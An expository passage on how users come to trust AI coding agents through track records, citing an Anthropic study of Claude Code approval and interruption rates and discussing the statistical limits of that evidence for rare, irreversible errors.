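Individual users also rely on track records. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people used Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently stopped checking every action in advance and instead stepped in when something looked wrong.

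This is sensible for faults that a user can see and undo. After 750 sessions without a serious mistake, the rule of three puts the rate below about 0.4% per session, but the record provides almost no evidence about events as rare as one in 100,000. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent before reaching 750 sessions, in which case the remaining users would seem more trusting than typical users would be after that many sessions.

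A user's long record with a model probably also covers several versions, and the user may have had the latest for only a few days. An experienced user could reasonably let a new version edit backed-up files without asking, but still require approval before it deletes the backups or submits a form to the police.
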